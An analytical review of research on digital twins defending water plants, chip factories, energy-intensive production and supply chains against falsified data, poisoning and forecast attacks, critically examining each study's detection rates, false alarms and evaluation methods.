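Kampourakis and colleagues tested whether a twin can still detect attacks when its data arrive late or incomplete. They used SWaT, BATADAL and HAI, another industrial control dataset, and trained a neural network on normal data to predict readings up to 10 time steps ahead. Their software scores how unusual the pattern of prediction errors is and adds up the scores with CUSUM. They set it up with complete, punctual data and then, without retraining, delayed the twin's input by 10 steps and removed some readings.

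| Data | Twin's input | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate, % | Average delay before alarm, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Punctual | 35 of 35 | 1.38 | 22 |
| SWaT | Late or incomplete | 35 of 35 | 1.65 | 26 |
| HAI | Punctual | 48 of 50 | 0.48 | 28 |
| HAI | Late or incomplete | 49 of 50 | 1.67 | 44 |
| BATADAL | Punctual | 2 of 5 | 0.50 | 10 |
| BATADAL | Late or incomplete | 4 of 5 | 1.67 | 12 |

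The paper defines the false-alarm rate as how often a new alarm begins during normal operation, which makes the rates look low. The software holds each alarm for 10 steps and then blocks new ones for 50, so at most one alarm can begin every 60 steps, a rate of 1.67 percent. If the published figures are rates per time step, the detector with late data raised false alarms almost as often as it could on all three datasets. For SWaT, which has one reading a second, that is about one false alarm a minute.

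An attack counted as detected if at least one alarm occurred during it, and the SWaT attacks lasted at least a few minutes. A timer that went off every minute would also have detected all of them, with an average delay of about 30 seconds. Even when data arrived on time, a false alarm began on SWaT about every 72 seconds. The HAI result with on-time data is better evidence, since false alarms there began only about once in 200 steps.

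Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that late data can make attacks easier to detect, because the number of attacks detected on BATADAL rose from two to four. But the false-alarm rate also more than tripled, so the extra detections may be due to the more frequent alarms.

The experiment also left the twin's model unchanged, so it doesn't show what happens as the plant ages. In *BALLAST*'s mass balance, if a worn pump moves 10 percent less water than its nominal 1.8 cubic metres an hour, r is 0.18, which is below the threshold. At 20 percent less, r is 0.36, which is above it. If the twin has meanwhile retrained on the worn pump's data and agrees with the sensors again, the software will wrongly report that somebody has manipulated the readings. *BALLAST* doesn't test this case, and the mistake would be more serious if the alarm triggered an automatic response.

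## Water treatment plants: letting the twin act during an attack

After a detector raises an alarm, a plant's operators can shut down or keep running. Shutting down limits the damage but stops the water supply. Continuing means setting pumps and valves according to readings that may be false. *Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an industrial shutdown at $100,000 to $5 million, and in its simulations recovery from a shutdown took over an hour. Suhail and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the plant enters a fail-safe state that keeps enough control of the process while staff look for the cause.

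A digital twin could manage that state automatically, but this creates a new feedback loop. The twin's alarm changes the pump commands, which change the readings that the twin then checks for signs of an attack. Because the twin has learned from normal operation, it may predict readings badly under the conditions that emergency commands create. The larger gaps between predicted and actual readings can then look like a continuing attack, so a false alarm could keep itself going.

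Two designs from the University of Extremadura in Spain give the twin different amounts of control. In i-SDT, which Homaei and colleagues published in March 2026, the twin guides the pumps and valves during an attack. In BALLAST, from October 2026, it can only block changes to the plant's computer network.

### How i-SDT recognises an attack

One neural network in i-SDT predicts each reading from the previous ten seconds of data. During training, Homaei and colleagues penalised predictions that broke the mass balance or the usual relation between flow and pressure loss in a pipe. Without the mass-balance penalty, the false-alarm rate on the SWaT recording rose from 3.3 to 6.7 percent.

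A second network uses the last 50 seconds of residuals to estimate the probabilities of normal operation, an attack on one stage of the plant, and a coordinated attack on several stages. The controller responds more cautiously to a coordinated attack.

The best competing detector had a false-alarm rate of 5.9 percent on SWaT, so i-SDT's 3.3 percent is a reduction of 44.1 percent. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours i-SDT. They trained it to separate the three classes but left the competing networks unchanged, adding only a simple classifier to each. Detection took 44 seconds on average and 127 seconds in the slowest case. When the attacker knew the network's internals and could make the larger of two sizes of change, 22 percent of attacks evaded detection.

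The attack labels are also doubtful. Homaei and colleagues count 18 of the 36 SWaT attacks as multi-stage, but Goh and colleagues, who carried out the attacks, counted six. This makes the scores for distinguishing multi-stage from single-stage attacks hard to interpret.

A false alarm matters more here than in a detector that only warns people, because it switches the plant to emergency control. If the 3.3 percent false alarm rate applies to one-second readings, as the paper's formula for hourly rates suggests, the plant would get about 48 minutes of false alarms a day. It returns to normal control only after 60 consecutive normal readings and a further 30-second check. If false alarms occurred at random moments, only 13 percent of 60-second periods would be free of them. In practice they cluster, and the worst hour, at 8.7 percent, came when settings changed between shifts. A stricter alarm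 threshold cut the overall rate to 1.1 percent but added 12.5 seconds to the average detection time.

### Planning with wider safety margins

Once i-SDT confirms an attack, model predictive control takes over. At each second it uses the twin to plan 15 seconds ahead, keeping the predicted readings inside the plant's limits by a margin:

margin = 1.96σ + 0.5ζ

Here σ is the twin's uncertainty about a reading. The software estimates σ by making 50 predictions, each with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and measuring how much they differ. If a tank's upper limit is 800 millimetres and σ is 10, the first term makes the controller aim to stay below about 780, or about 761 if σ doubles.

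The second term depends on the probabilities from the attack classifier:

ζ = (P(single-stage) + 2P(multi-stage)) / P(normal)

This ratio can become very large. The second term is 99 when the classifier is 99 percent sure of a multi-stage attack, and 999 when it is 99.9 percent sure. If levels are in millimetres, a margin of 999 leaves no permitted level in a tank whose alarm limits are 300 millimetres apart. Homaei and colleagues smooth ζ over a few seconds and reduce it for later steps of the plan, but they set no practical upper limit. Their proof that the controller can always find a valid plan assumes that some permitted range remains.

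Wider margins also don't remove the false data. The twin predicts from ten seconds of readings, and an attack typically lasts 44 seconds before i-SDT detects it, so the attacker may have falsified every reading the twin is using by then. The paper doesn't describe any step for finding the false sensor and discarding its readings. If a reading is 2 metres too high, only a margin wider than 2 metres protects the tank. The paper's stability result accounts for false readings, but the plant can stray further from its safe setting as the falsification grows, and the result doesn't guarantee that it stays within its limits.

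If the twin and the sensors disagree too much, i-SDT hands control to a simple hardware safety system, which may shut the plant down. This is a sensible fallback, but an attacker who wants to stop the water supply could trigger it with a crude false reading. Attackers have also targeted safety systems themselves. Homaei and colleagues cite the Triton malware, which attacked a petrochemical plant's emergency shutdown systems in 2017.

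### Why the controller needed a separate simulator

Recorded data can test a detector, but not a controller, because the recorded water level does not change when the controller slows a pump. Testing the controller on its own twin would be circular, because the test plant would share any mistakes in the twin and the controller's predictions would always come true.

Homaei and colleagues therefore built a separate simulator from the equations for flows and tank levels, with no parameters taken from the twin. It matched normal SWaT operation to within 4.1 percent. The controller used the twin to plan its commands, and the simulator calculated their effects. The table shows the results for the 36 SWaT attacks.

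| Response | Disruption cost (shutdown = 1) | Safety violations, % | Recovery time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | 1.000 | 0 | 3,847 |
| Earlier twin-based controller | 0.614 | 6.9 | 378 |
| i-SDT without safety margins | 0.563 | 8.3 | 412 |
| i-SDT | 0.437 | 2.1 | 267 |

The cost combines lost production, the expense of restarting, and how far important readings stray from their safe values. i-SDT's cost was 56.3 percent lower than a shutdown's, but only 29 percent lower than the earlier twin-based controller's. Its remaining violations were brief, and no reading went more than 10 percent past a limit. These figures cover only attacks, so they leave out the cost of switching to emergency control after a false alarm.

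To test what happens when the twin and the plant diverge, Homaei and colleagues increased the variance of the simulator's random disturbances by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent. This is a mild test, though they describe it as a worst case. Typical disturbances grow with the square root of the variance, so even the largest increase enlarged them by only 9.5 percent. A worn pump or a blocked pipe would instead cause a steady error in one direction. The paper reports no separate results for the four levels, so it doesn't show how quickly performance declines as the mismatch grows.

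The design also leaves out attacks on chemical dosing and attacks that send false commands directly to pumps and valves. The recorded SWaT attacks include false commands, such as one that opened an inlet valve to make a tank overflow.

### A twin that can only block changes

An intruder in a plant's network first has to find out which address belongs to which controller. *BALLAST* makes this harder by changing the addresses every few minutes, a technique called moving target defence. The plant's own devices keep their real addresses, and the network switches translate between these and the changing ones. But a badly timed change can lose a command and leave a valve in the wrong position until the controller's next cycle, half a second later.

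Before each address change, the twin forecasts the plant's condition for the next ten seconds. The software allows the change only if two tank levels and one acidity reading would stay well inside their alarm limits. For example, the first tank's limits are 500 and 800 millimetres, and its forecast level must stay between about 541 and 759. If any forecast falls outside its permitted range, the old addresses remain for another interval, which happened with about 10 percent of proposed changes.

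The tests consisted of 50 runs of 30 minutes each on an emulated network connected to a simulator of SWaT. RL-MTD, the closest published method, also learns when to change addresses, but it doesn't use a twin.

| Defence | Probes that reached a device, % | Time to map the network, seconds | Safety violations in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 12 | 0 |
| RL-MTD | 12.4 | 311 | 5 |
| *BALLAST* | 14.8 | 296 | 0 |

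*BALLAST* cut successful reconnaissance, the share of the intruder's probes that reached a device, by 85 percent. Without a defence, that share is high because the intruder finds all seven devices in 12 seconds and then keeps probing them. With *BALLAST*, the intruder still needed only about five minutes to map the network. RL-MTD did slightly better on both measures, so the improvement comes from changing addresses and blocking suspicious probes, not from the twin.

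The twin is meant to prevent the defence from harming the plant. The plant had no violations when its addresses never changed, so the five under RL-MTD, all acidity readings outside the alarm limits, were side effects of the defence. A difference of five to zero is weak evidence on its own, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5.6 percent of the time, according to the paper's statistical test. The average squared error in acidity control is more convincing, at 0.048 with *BALLAST*, 0.920 with RL-MTD and 0.042 with no defence.

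With no violations in 50 runs, the paper gives 5.8 percent as its 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a violation per run. If the chance were that high, 50 clean runs would still occur with probability 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. Each run lasts half an hour, so the results are still compatible with nearly three violations a day.

When the researchers removed the blocking rule, violations rose to eight. But they didn't test whether a simpler rule, such as allowing changes only when current readings are near the middle of their range, would work as well. They point out that a network change disturbs the plant for tens of milliseconds, while a tank takes minutes to respond, so a ten-second forecast may add little.

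In a separate test, the researchers made the twin's simulated equipment less efficient and left the plant unchanged, so the two no longer matched. An error of 10 percent in pump efficiency led to one violation in 50 runs, and 15 percent more friction in a valve led to three. A combination of faults led to five, as many as RL-MTD had without any twin. The share of hostile probes that the defence detected also fell, from 94 to 78 percent.

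### Poisoning the retraining data

Because equipment wears, *BALLAST*'s twin needs periodic retraining on the plant's stored records. In the poisoning test, the attacker could falsify up to 10 percent of those records. The attack succeeded if the retrained twin approved a network change that took the plant outside its safe range. An independent mass-balance monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 78.5 to 12.1 percent. The paper says these results come from 100 trials but doesn't explain the fractional percentages, which shouldn't occur if each trial either succeeds or fails.

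The monitor checks the readings against the valve and pump commands without using the twin. It raises an alarm if the twin and the sensors agree to within 5 percent of the safe range but the water balance fails, or if they differ by more than that but the balance holds.

The second rule applies only if the disagreement appears within an hour, because wear causes a similar disagreement over weeks. An attacker who poisons the records gradually over several rounds of retraining might avoid triggering it. The published test results aren't broken down by rule or by whether the poisoning was slow or sudden.

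The first rule can also fail when an attacker falsifies the live acidity readings. A water balance can't reveal the false readings, because acidity doesn't affect the volume of water. If the twin has learned from similar false records, it will also agree with the sensor.

The design assumes that the attacker can't alter the twin's stored parameters or the software that controls the network. A security chip checks the parameters when the computer starts. This check would detect a replaced model file, but not a model that an attacker had influenced through its training data, because that file is the one the plant meant to install.

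### When the twin itself is compromised

A defence based on a twin gives attackers a new target. Suhail and colleagues argue that an attacker who corrupts the twin can stop it from recognising misbehaviour, or use its link to the plant to steer the machinery. In an opinion article, *The Perils of Leveraging Evil Digital Twins as Security-Enhancing Enablers*, Suhail, Iqbal and Jurdak (2024) repeat the warning and call for checks on a twin's inputs and outputs.

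i-SDT does little to stop a corrupted twin from hiding an attack. Its classifier works on the twin's residuals, and Homaei and colleagues assume that the training data is clean. If it isn't, the safety margins may not help either. All 50 predictions behind the uncertainty estimate come from the same trained network, so they can agree on the same wrong answer and keep the margin narrow. The hardware fallback depends on a disagreement between the twin and the sensors, so it would not respond if both were wrong in the same way. A float switch wired directly to a pump would still stop a tank from overflowing, because it uses neither.

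*BALLAST*'s mass-balance monitor is a better answer because it doesn't depend on the twin, though it covers only water volumes. *BALLAST* also limits what a corrupted twin can do to the plant. The twin could approve a badly timed address change, as in the poisoning test, or block every change and leave the network as easy to map as before, but it could not set a pump speed. Under i-SDT, it could influence every pump command, just as a corrupted twin in a factory could influence the production schedule.

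Neither design handles an attacker who falsifies everything consistently. Homaei and colleagues call this "highly improbable" because it would take simultaneous access to all of a plant's controllers. That is true of an attack on every balance in the plant at once, but an attack on SWaT's first tank would take access to only one controller. Insiders may also have the necessary access. The 2024 survey *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* calls insider attacks a significant weakness and notes that people with full access to a plant's control systems can corrupt the physical process and, through it, the twin.

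An attacker needs both access to the plant and knowledge of how it behaves. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, simulated attackers who estimate a model of a water plant and use it to hide their control of the process. How well the attack stayed hidden depended on the noise in the system and the accuracy of the attacker's model.

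The evidence for both designs comes from overlapping teams. Homaei, Caro and Ávila co-wrote both papers and a third, *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025), which describes another defensive twin evaluated partly on SWaT data. No independent group appears to have published a replication of i-SDT or *BALLAST*. Homaei and colleagues promise to release i-SDT's code once a journal accepts the paper. Neither i-SDT nor *BALLAST* has run on a working plant. *BALLAST*'s network protocol may not suit all industrial hardware, because some commercial switches become very slow when old and new address rules overlap. The *BALLAST* team is preparing tests with water utilities on Siemens S7-1500 controllers and expects preliminary results in early 2027.

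## Factories: scheduling twins in chip making and energy-intensive production

A factory's scheduling twin decides which job runs on which machine, and when. False data can make it waste hours of production even while every machine runs normally and every product passes inspection. Safety devices such as the float switch on a water tank would not react, because nothing physically dangerous happens.

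### Queues that look full and masks that look missing

Photolithography machines, which cost $100 million to $200 million each, print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a mask called a reticle. Wafers travel in batches called lots, and a lot can start only when a machine has room in its queue and the right reticle is available. Dodge, Pedrielli and Jevtić (2023), in *A Testing Based Approach for Security Analysis of Smart Semiconductor Systems*, simulated a process in which a digital twin assigns the lots and reticles.

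The attacker has already broken into the twin but can't damage equipment or wafers, and can only make a machine's queue look full or a reticle look unavailable for 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) at a time. No new lots join a queue while it looks full. If a reticle looks unavailable, new operations can't use it, so the twin has to fetch a copy from storage or send the lot back to the main loading bay.

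The factory uses a control chart to monitor cycle time, the time a lot takes from entering the process to leaving it. The chart flags any lot whose cycle time is more than a set number of standard deviations from the average in normal operation. A limit of 1.96 standard deviations would flag about 5 percent of lots even without an attack. The chart runs separately from the twin because a compromised twin could hide the delays.

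The attacker wants to slow production without setting off the chart too often, so the search for an attack minimises the larger of two numbers:

- φ₁, the probability that the average delay falls short of a chosen target
- φ₂, the share of finished lots that the chart flags

Doing nothing scores badly because φ₁ is 1, and blocking everything scores badly because φ₂ is high. Once an attack reliably reaches the target delay, further delay earns no reward.

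### Slower production and a few more alarms

In a small version with two machines and 27 reticles, even fairly rare attacks on the reticles for a single product type pushed the share of flagged lots above 10 percent. Attacks on machines caused similar delays but fewer flagged lots.

Dodge and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably depends on how many lots share the delay. If a queue looks full, lots can go to another machine, which makes many of them slightly late. A missing reticle delays only the lots that need it, but may delay them for a long time. Suppose the average delay over 100 lots is one hour. If every lot is an hour late, most stay within the limits. If ten lots are each ten hours late, the chart will probably flag all ten.

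Attacking several machines or several reticles together brought diminishing returns. A likely reason is that the delays overlap. If a machine is already idle because one reticle looks missing, making a second reticle look missing adds no delay during that time.

The larger simulation had 10 machines and 45 reticles. Deciding whether to attack each one in each of 100 periods would have required 5,500 choices. The researchers cut this to 55 by choosing one attack frequency for each target, such as every fourth period. An evolutionary search, similar to the one in the heat exchanger study, then tried 75 attack plans at a time for up to 25 rounds.

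All 15 runs of the full search reached the target of 3,500 seconds of extra cycle time, an increase of about 6 percent. The chart flagged 8.3 percent of lots on average, against a desired 5 percent. Each run found a different plan with a similar result, so many attacks may work about equally well, or the searches may have stopped before finding the best one.

Dodge and colleagues call this an "undetectability rate" above 90 percent, but it measures the share of lots that look normal, not the chance that the attack goes unnoticed. If cycle times follow a normal distribution, delaying every lot by about half a standard deviation would raise the flagged share from 5 to roughly 8 percent. The average of 36 independent lots has one sixth the standard deviation of a single lot, so the same delay would shift that average by about three of its standard deviations. A chart of averages could therefore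 reveal the attack fairly quickly, although a real factory would need to average more than 36 lots because lots in the same queue tend to be late together. Dodge and colleagues accept that someone would eventually discover the attack.

A 6 percent longer cycle time also doesn't necessarily reduce output by 6 percent. If a factory always has 160 lots in progress and each takes 16 hours, 10 lots leave per hour. If each takes 17 hours, only 9.4 leave. But if the factory keeps admitting 10 lots an hour and the machines can still handle them, 10 will keep leaving, with 170 in progress instead of 160. The paper treats output as inversely proportional to cycle time, which is true only if the number of lots in progress stays fixed.

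The attack may be harder to plan in a real factory, which can have thousands of reticles. Dodge and colleagues expect the search to become impractical at that size without a way to group the targets.

### False electricity prices

Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by producing more when power is cheap, a practice called demand response. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) tests what happens when someone falsifies the data used to forecast prices.

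A neural network predicts the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. A scheduling program uses the predictions to choose how much power the factory will draw each hour. The factory has to produce a fixed amount per day and stay within limits on power, storage and how fast production can change. Kortmann and Cramer then calculated the factory's electricity bill at the actual prices.

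The attacker knows the network's internals and uses one of two methods. The untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible. The mirror attack is designed to make cheap hours look expensive and expensive hours look cheap. The untargeted attack caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factory more.

An example that is not from the study shows why. A factory needs 2 megawatt-hours over two hours and can draw between 0.5 and 1.5 megawatts. The true prices for the two hours are €40 and €100 per megawatt-hour. Running steadily at 1 megawatt would cost €140.

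| Forecast prices, € | Average error, € | Power drawn, MW | Actual bill, € |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 100 (correct) | 0 | 1.5, then 0.5 | 110 |
| 90 and 150 | 50 | 1.5, then 0.5 | 110 |
| 60 and 80 | 20 | 1.5, then 0.5 | 110 |
| 75 and 65 | 35 | 0.5, then 1.5 | 170 |

Adding €50 to both prices does no harm. The factory has to buy the same total amount of electricity, so every schedule looks €100 more expensive and the cheapest one stays the same. An error that only narrows the gap between the prices also leaves the schedule unchanged. The factory loses money only when the error reverses their order. With 24 hours and limited storage there are many more possible schedules, but small errors still often leave the best one unchanged. *Mind the Intention* found a similar mismatch between forecast error and operating cost on power grids.

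Kortmann and Cramer measure an attack's strength roughly in standard deviations of the inputs, and consider 0.1 the most a person might overlook. At that strength, the simulated factories kept about 90 percent or more of their savings. The table shows the mirror attack's effect on four electrolysis processes in November 2024, with the share of savings lost in brackets.

| Process | Savings without attack, € | Lost at strength 0.1, € | Lost at strength 0.5, € |
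|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 81,000 | 2,900 (4%) | 60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine and alkali | 9,000 | 600 (7%) | 8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | 305,000 | 16,800 (6%) | 401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen | 896,000 | 40,900 (5%) | 785,500 (88%) |

At the higher strength, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run steadily. But Kortmann and Cramer say a person would easily notice an attack that strong, because the altered wind forecast contains sudden jumps. They chose the 0.1 limit by looking at graphs of the altered inputs and didn't test any detection software. The 90 percent figure therefore depends on someone looking at the inputs.

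The mirror attack did less damage in summer, when solar power shapes the daily price pattern so strongly that the attack could not easily reverse it. Even at strength 0.5, factories kept a financial benefit in summer, whereas the same attack wiped out nearly all of the benefit in winter.

The process limits also contain the damage because they are part of the scheduling program, not the falsified data. A false price can't make the program exceed the factory's maximum power or skip part of the day's production. In the chip simulation, the attacker falsifies the list of machines and reticles that the twin can use. One false entry can rule out the best schedule, so a scheduler may tolerate quite large price errors but be much more sensitive to false information about its equipment.

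A real attacker would probably know less about the forecasting network, which would weaken the attack. But the mirror attack is a simple rule that does not account for a particular factory's storage or power limits, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that a more tailored attack could cost the factory more.

### Checking the twin against the factory floor

A chip factory could check the twin's data against direct measurements. If the twin lists a reticle as missing, a scanner in the storage rack could show whether it is there, and if the twin shows a full queue, a sensor could count the lots in it. These devices would need to send their readings to the checking software without going through the twin. Dodge and colleagues didn't test such a check.

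The closest experiment is *CoFacS* (Lenz, Schachtschneider and colleagues, 2025), which simulated an entire table-sized model factory where a gripper, warehouse, furnace, mill and sorting station handle small coloured cylinders. The simulated gripper's position readings differed from the real ones by at most 0.11 percent. When the researchers removed a cylinder after the furnace step, the transport system's readings lacked their usual second peak in both the model factory and the simulation. Software could compare that signal with the production record, which would still list the cylinder as in progress. A false "reticle missing" entry is the reverse case, where the object is present but the record lists it as missing.

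Lenz and colleagues also tested four intrusion detectors on their simulation. All four detected false commands that changed how the machines behaved. The detector that checks whether process values stay within their normal range missed an intruder who only scanned the network. It would probably also miss a queue that falsely appears full, because a full queue is a normal state. A detector that checks timing might detect that a machine was idle for too long.

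Machine settings can reveal an attack that is hard to see in the product. Sivasubramanian, Pedrielli and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twin Based Cyber-Attack Detection for Manufacturing Systems*, simulated a machine that spins a wafer to spread a light-sensitive coating. An attacker falsifies the coating's initial thickness, which the machine uses to choose the spin speed. The formula in the paper can be written as

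1/h² = 1/h₀² + K,

where h₀ is the initial thickness, h is the final thickness and K rises with the square of the spin speed. The coating starts at 1,050 micrometres and should end at 60, so 1/h₀² is only about 0.3 percent of 1/h². Even if the attacker halves the reported initial thickness, the machine spins only about 0.5 percent too slowly and the coating ends up about 0.5 percent too thick. Random variation in the simulation was up to 5 percent, enough to hide that. Spin speed showed the attacks more clearly than final thickness did. In a chip factory, the equivalent would be to monitor how often machines swap reticles or stand idle, as well as how long lots take.

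Some defences have run on real equipment, mostly 3D printers. In *Digital Twin-Based Cyber-Attack Detection Framework for Cyber-Physical Manufacturing Systems*, Balta, Pease and colleagues (2023) staged faults and attacks on an ordinary 3D printer, and their twin-based software detected them. According to NIST, the researchers plan to try more varied and aggressive attacks, and probably to test a fleet of printers.

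*Operational resilience of additively manufactured parts to stealthy cyberphysical attacks* presents two digital twins that go beyond detecting attacks and correct the part without stopping the printer. One repairs altered shapes, such as a missing rounded corner, without access to the original design. The other uses reinforcement learning to adjust the process and limit small defects such as voids. Both worked in tests on a real printing testbed. However, they protect only the shape and quality of individual parts and do not protect a factory's production schedule.

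A factory can also plan for attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Production Planning with Cybersecurity Constraints in Industrial IoT*, modelled an assembly unit for car steering parts, with four machine tools and two robots. Their software runs each candidate schedule in a digital twin while a second program simulates attacks. When a simulated attack stops one machine, the twin calculates the delays at later steps. For example, if a machine stops for an hour and the next one has 20 minutes of parts waiting, the second machine loses only 40 minutes. The software looks for schedules that balance production time, energy use and expected losses from attacks.

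These expected losses depend on the planner's assumptions about how likely each attack is. The schedule may also be no safer if an attacker controls the twin that tests it. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* recommends isolating a twin's simulation functions from outside access, for example with one-way data links.

### No measurements from working factories

Neither scheduling attack has been tried in a working factory. Lenz and colleagues explain that live production lines are too critical for such tests, and that earlier public virtual factory testbeds cover only one production step. A factory could still safely learn something about these attacks by feeding false machine states to an offline copy of its scheduler and comparing the resulting schedule with the real one.

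Known attacks on factories have often been much more obvious than a 6 percent delay. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware shut down five Renault-Nissan plants for several days, as Dodge and colleagues note. A 6 percent delay would be much harder to attribute to an attacker, because breakdowns and changes in the product mix also slow a factory down.

The two scheduling studies also don't show whether customers would receive anything late. Kortmann and Cramer fix each day's production in advance, so an attack can change only the electricity bill. Dodge and colleagues stop measuring when a lot leaves photolithography. A lot that leaves an hour late might spend an hour less waiting for the next process, or it might miss its slot there and fall further behind.

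## Supply chains: how forecast errors grow between firms

A false forecast can spread between firms before any goods are late. A shop forecasts its sales and orders from a wholesaler, which uses those orders to forecast demand and then buys from a manufacturer. If somebody falsifies the shop's sales figures, the wholesaler receives a genuine order for the wrong amount.

Supply chains enlarge such errors even without an attacker. When customer demand rises slightly, the wholesaler's orders usually rise more than the retailer's, and the manufacturer's rise more again. This growth in order swings is called the bullwhip effect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies it with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and only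 the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks, and many players forget the stock they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. Other causes of the bullwhip effect include forecasting methods, ordering in large batches, price changes and rationing.

### How a jump of 10 becomes a jump of 27

Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi (2000) modelled the part of the effect that comes from forecasting. Each firm forecasts by averaging demand over the last p periods. It aims to have enough stock, in the warehouse or on order, to cover the lead time L, which is the number of periods an order takes to arrive. Each period it orders what it has just sold, plus any increase in that target. If demand jumps by J for one period, the average rises by J/p and the target by LJ/p, so the order rises by

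J + LJ/p = J(1 + L/p).

The next firm treats this larger jump as its own demand and multiplies it again.

Suppose three firms each average demand over five periods and have a lead time of two periods, so each multiplies a jump in demand by 1 + 2/5 = 1.4. Somebody places a false online order for 10 units, and the first firm's software records it as a sale. The firm's average rises by 2 and its target by 4, so it orders 14 extra units. The second firm then orders 19.6 extra units and the third 27.4.

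Five periods later the false sale drops out of the first firm's average, and orders swing the other way. The first firm orders 4 units fewer than normal, the second 11.2 fewer and the third 23.5 fewer. Each firm's net extra orders eventually add up to 10 units, the surplus left in the first firm's warehouse. Most of the harm to the other firms comes from the swing in orders, because a manufacturer may pay for overtime one week and have idle machines a few weeks later.

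Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi measure the effect as the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. For random demand, the ratio at the first firm is at least 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p², or 2.12 in this example. This is the sum of the squares of the first firm's two swings per unit of demand, 1.4² + 0.4². A longer average reduces the effect but makes the firms respond more slowly to a real change in demand. With 20 periods instead of five, the three orders would rise by only 11, 12.1 and 13.3.

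### What sharing sales data does to a false figure

Firms can reduce the bullwhip effect if they all forecast from the same customer sales data. In the example, each firm then adds 4 to its target instead of reacting to the enlarged order it receives, so successive orders rise by 14, 18 and 22. But if the shared data is false, the error reaches every firm at once. Whether sharing helps depends on what the attacker falsifies.

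If the attacker alters only the sales history that the forecasting software reads, the stock records stay correct. The first firm therefore doesn't order replacements for 10 units it never sold, but it still raises its target by 4.

| What the attacker falsifies | Data each firm forecasts from | Extra order, first firm | Extra order, second firm | Extra order, third firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer order | Orders it receives | 14 | 19.6 | 27.4 |
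| A customer order | Shared customer data | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Sales history only | Orders it receives | 4 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Sales history only | Shared customer data | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Sharing makes the attack on the sales history worse, because all three firms read the false figure and each adds 4. In this model, sharing also makes the attack worse for the last firm in any chain of up to six firms.

However, sharing also lets the second firm check the sales data against the orders it receives. A real sale of 10 units should lead to an order for 14 extra. If the shared data shows the sale but the order is only 4 above normal, the two records do not match. An attacker would have to falsify the order as well to hide the mismatch.

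### Attacks on sales forecasts

Published studies of attacks on sales forecasts cover only a single firm. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) simulates a supermarket that uses 70 days of sales figures to decide how much of one product to stock for a weekend. With correct figures, the most profitable amount was 136 units. An attacker who falsified the last three weeks of figures reduced that to 116 units. Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of at least 20 percent, but 116 is only about 15 percent below 136.

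The supermarket also ran a monitor that compared the model's predictions with those of an alternative model and accumulated the evidence over several days. When Naveiro searched for the smallest total change that would achieve the goal, the attack set off the monitor. Another attack lowered weekend sales gradually over three weekends and did not set it off, because the model adapted to each fall. A water plant's detector can miss a slowly drifting tank level in much the same way.

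Naveiro's attacker knows the forecasting model, the data and the profit calculation, as an insider might. Naveiro did not test a stock count as a way to detect the attack. It would work like the mass-balance check on a water tank. If the recorded sales are too low, the shelves will hold less stock than the records show. But theft and damage also cause discrepancies, so a small falsification could go unnoticed.

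Data poisoning can also distort sales forecasts. *Manipulating Supply Chain Demand Forecasting With Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, from 2023, examined this for linear regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. The attacker controls the forecast for one chosen case without spoiling the model's overall performance. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect such an attack. If a firm forecasts sales of 1,000 products and the error for one of them rises by 50 percentage points, the average error rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

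Attackers can also tamper with the messages that firms' software exchanges. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) tested learned agents that tell each other about demand for several products. One simulated attack shuffled the demand figures among the products, and another reported the most requested products as the least requested. Shuffling leaves total demand unchanged, so a check on the total would not detect it.

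### Language models that place the orders

In recent experiments, language models place the orders, though so far without an attacker. When Long and colleagues replaced the Beer Game's four players with language-model agents, the best setup had costs up to 80 percent lower than those of student teams. But agents facing identical demand could order very differently from one run to the next, and the differences grew from the retailer to the factory. Without a stable pattern of normal orders, a false order would be harder to spot.

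*MANGO Arena* (2026) tested agents running on three different language models, and all three amplified the variation in demand, largely because the agents ordered in batches even though the game charged no fixed cost for placing an order. One retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The chain still filled at least 94 percent of customer demand in every game, so a company that monitored only its service to customers would miss much of the disruption to its suppliers. The agents also posted their orders, stock levels and forecasts on a shared message board, where an attacker who controlled one agent could mislead the rest.

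Agents can overreact even to accurate information. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory. Six days before a possible typhoon, all four firms received a warning of a 50 percent chance that it would close the importer's port for three days. Four days later, an update changed the chance to 70 or 30 percent. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer had only two days after the first warning to order anything that would arrive before the port closed.

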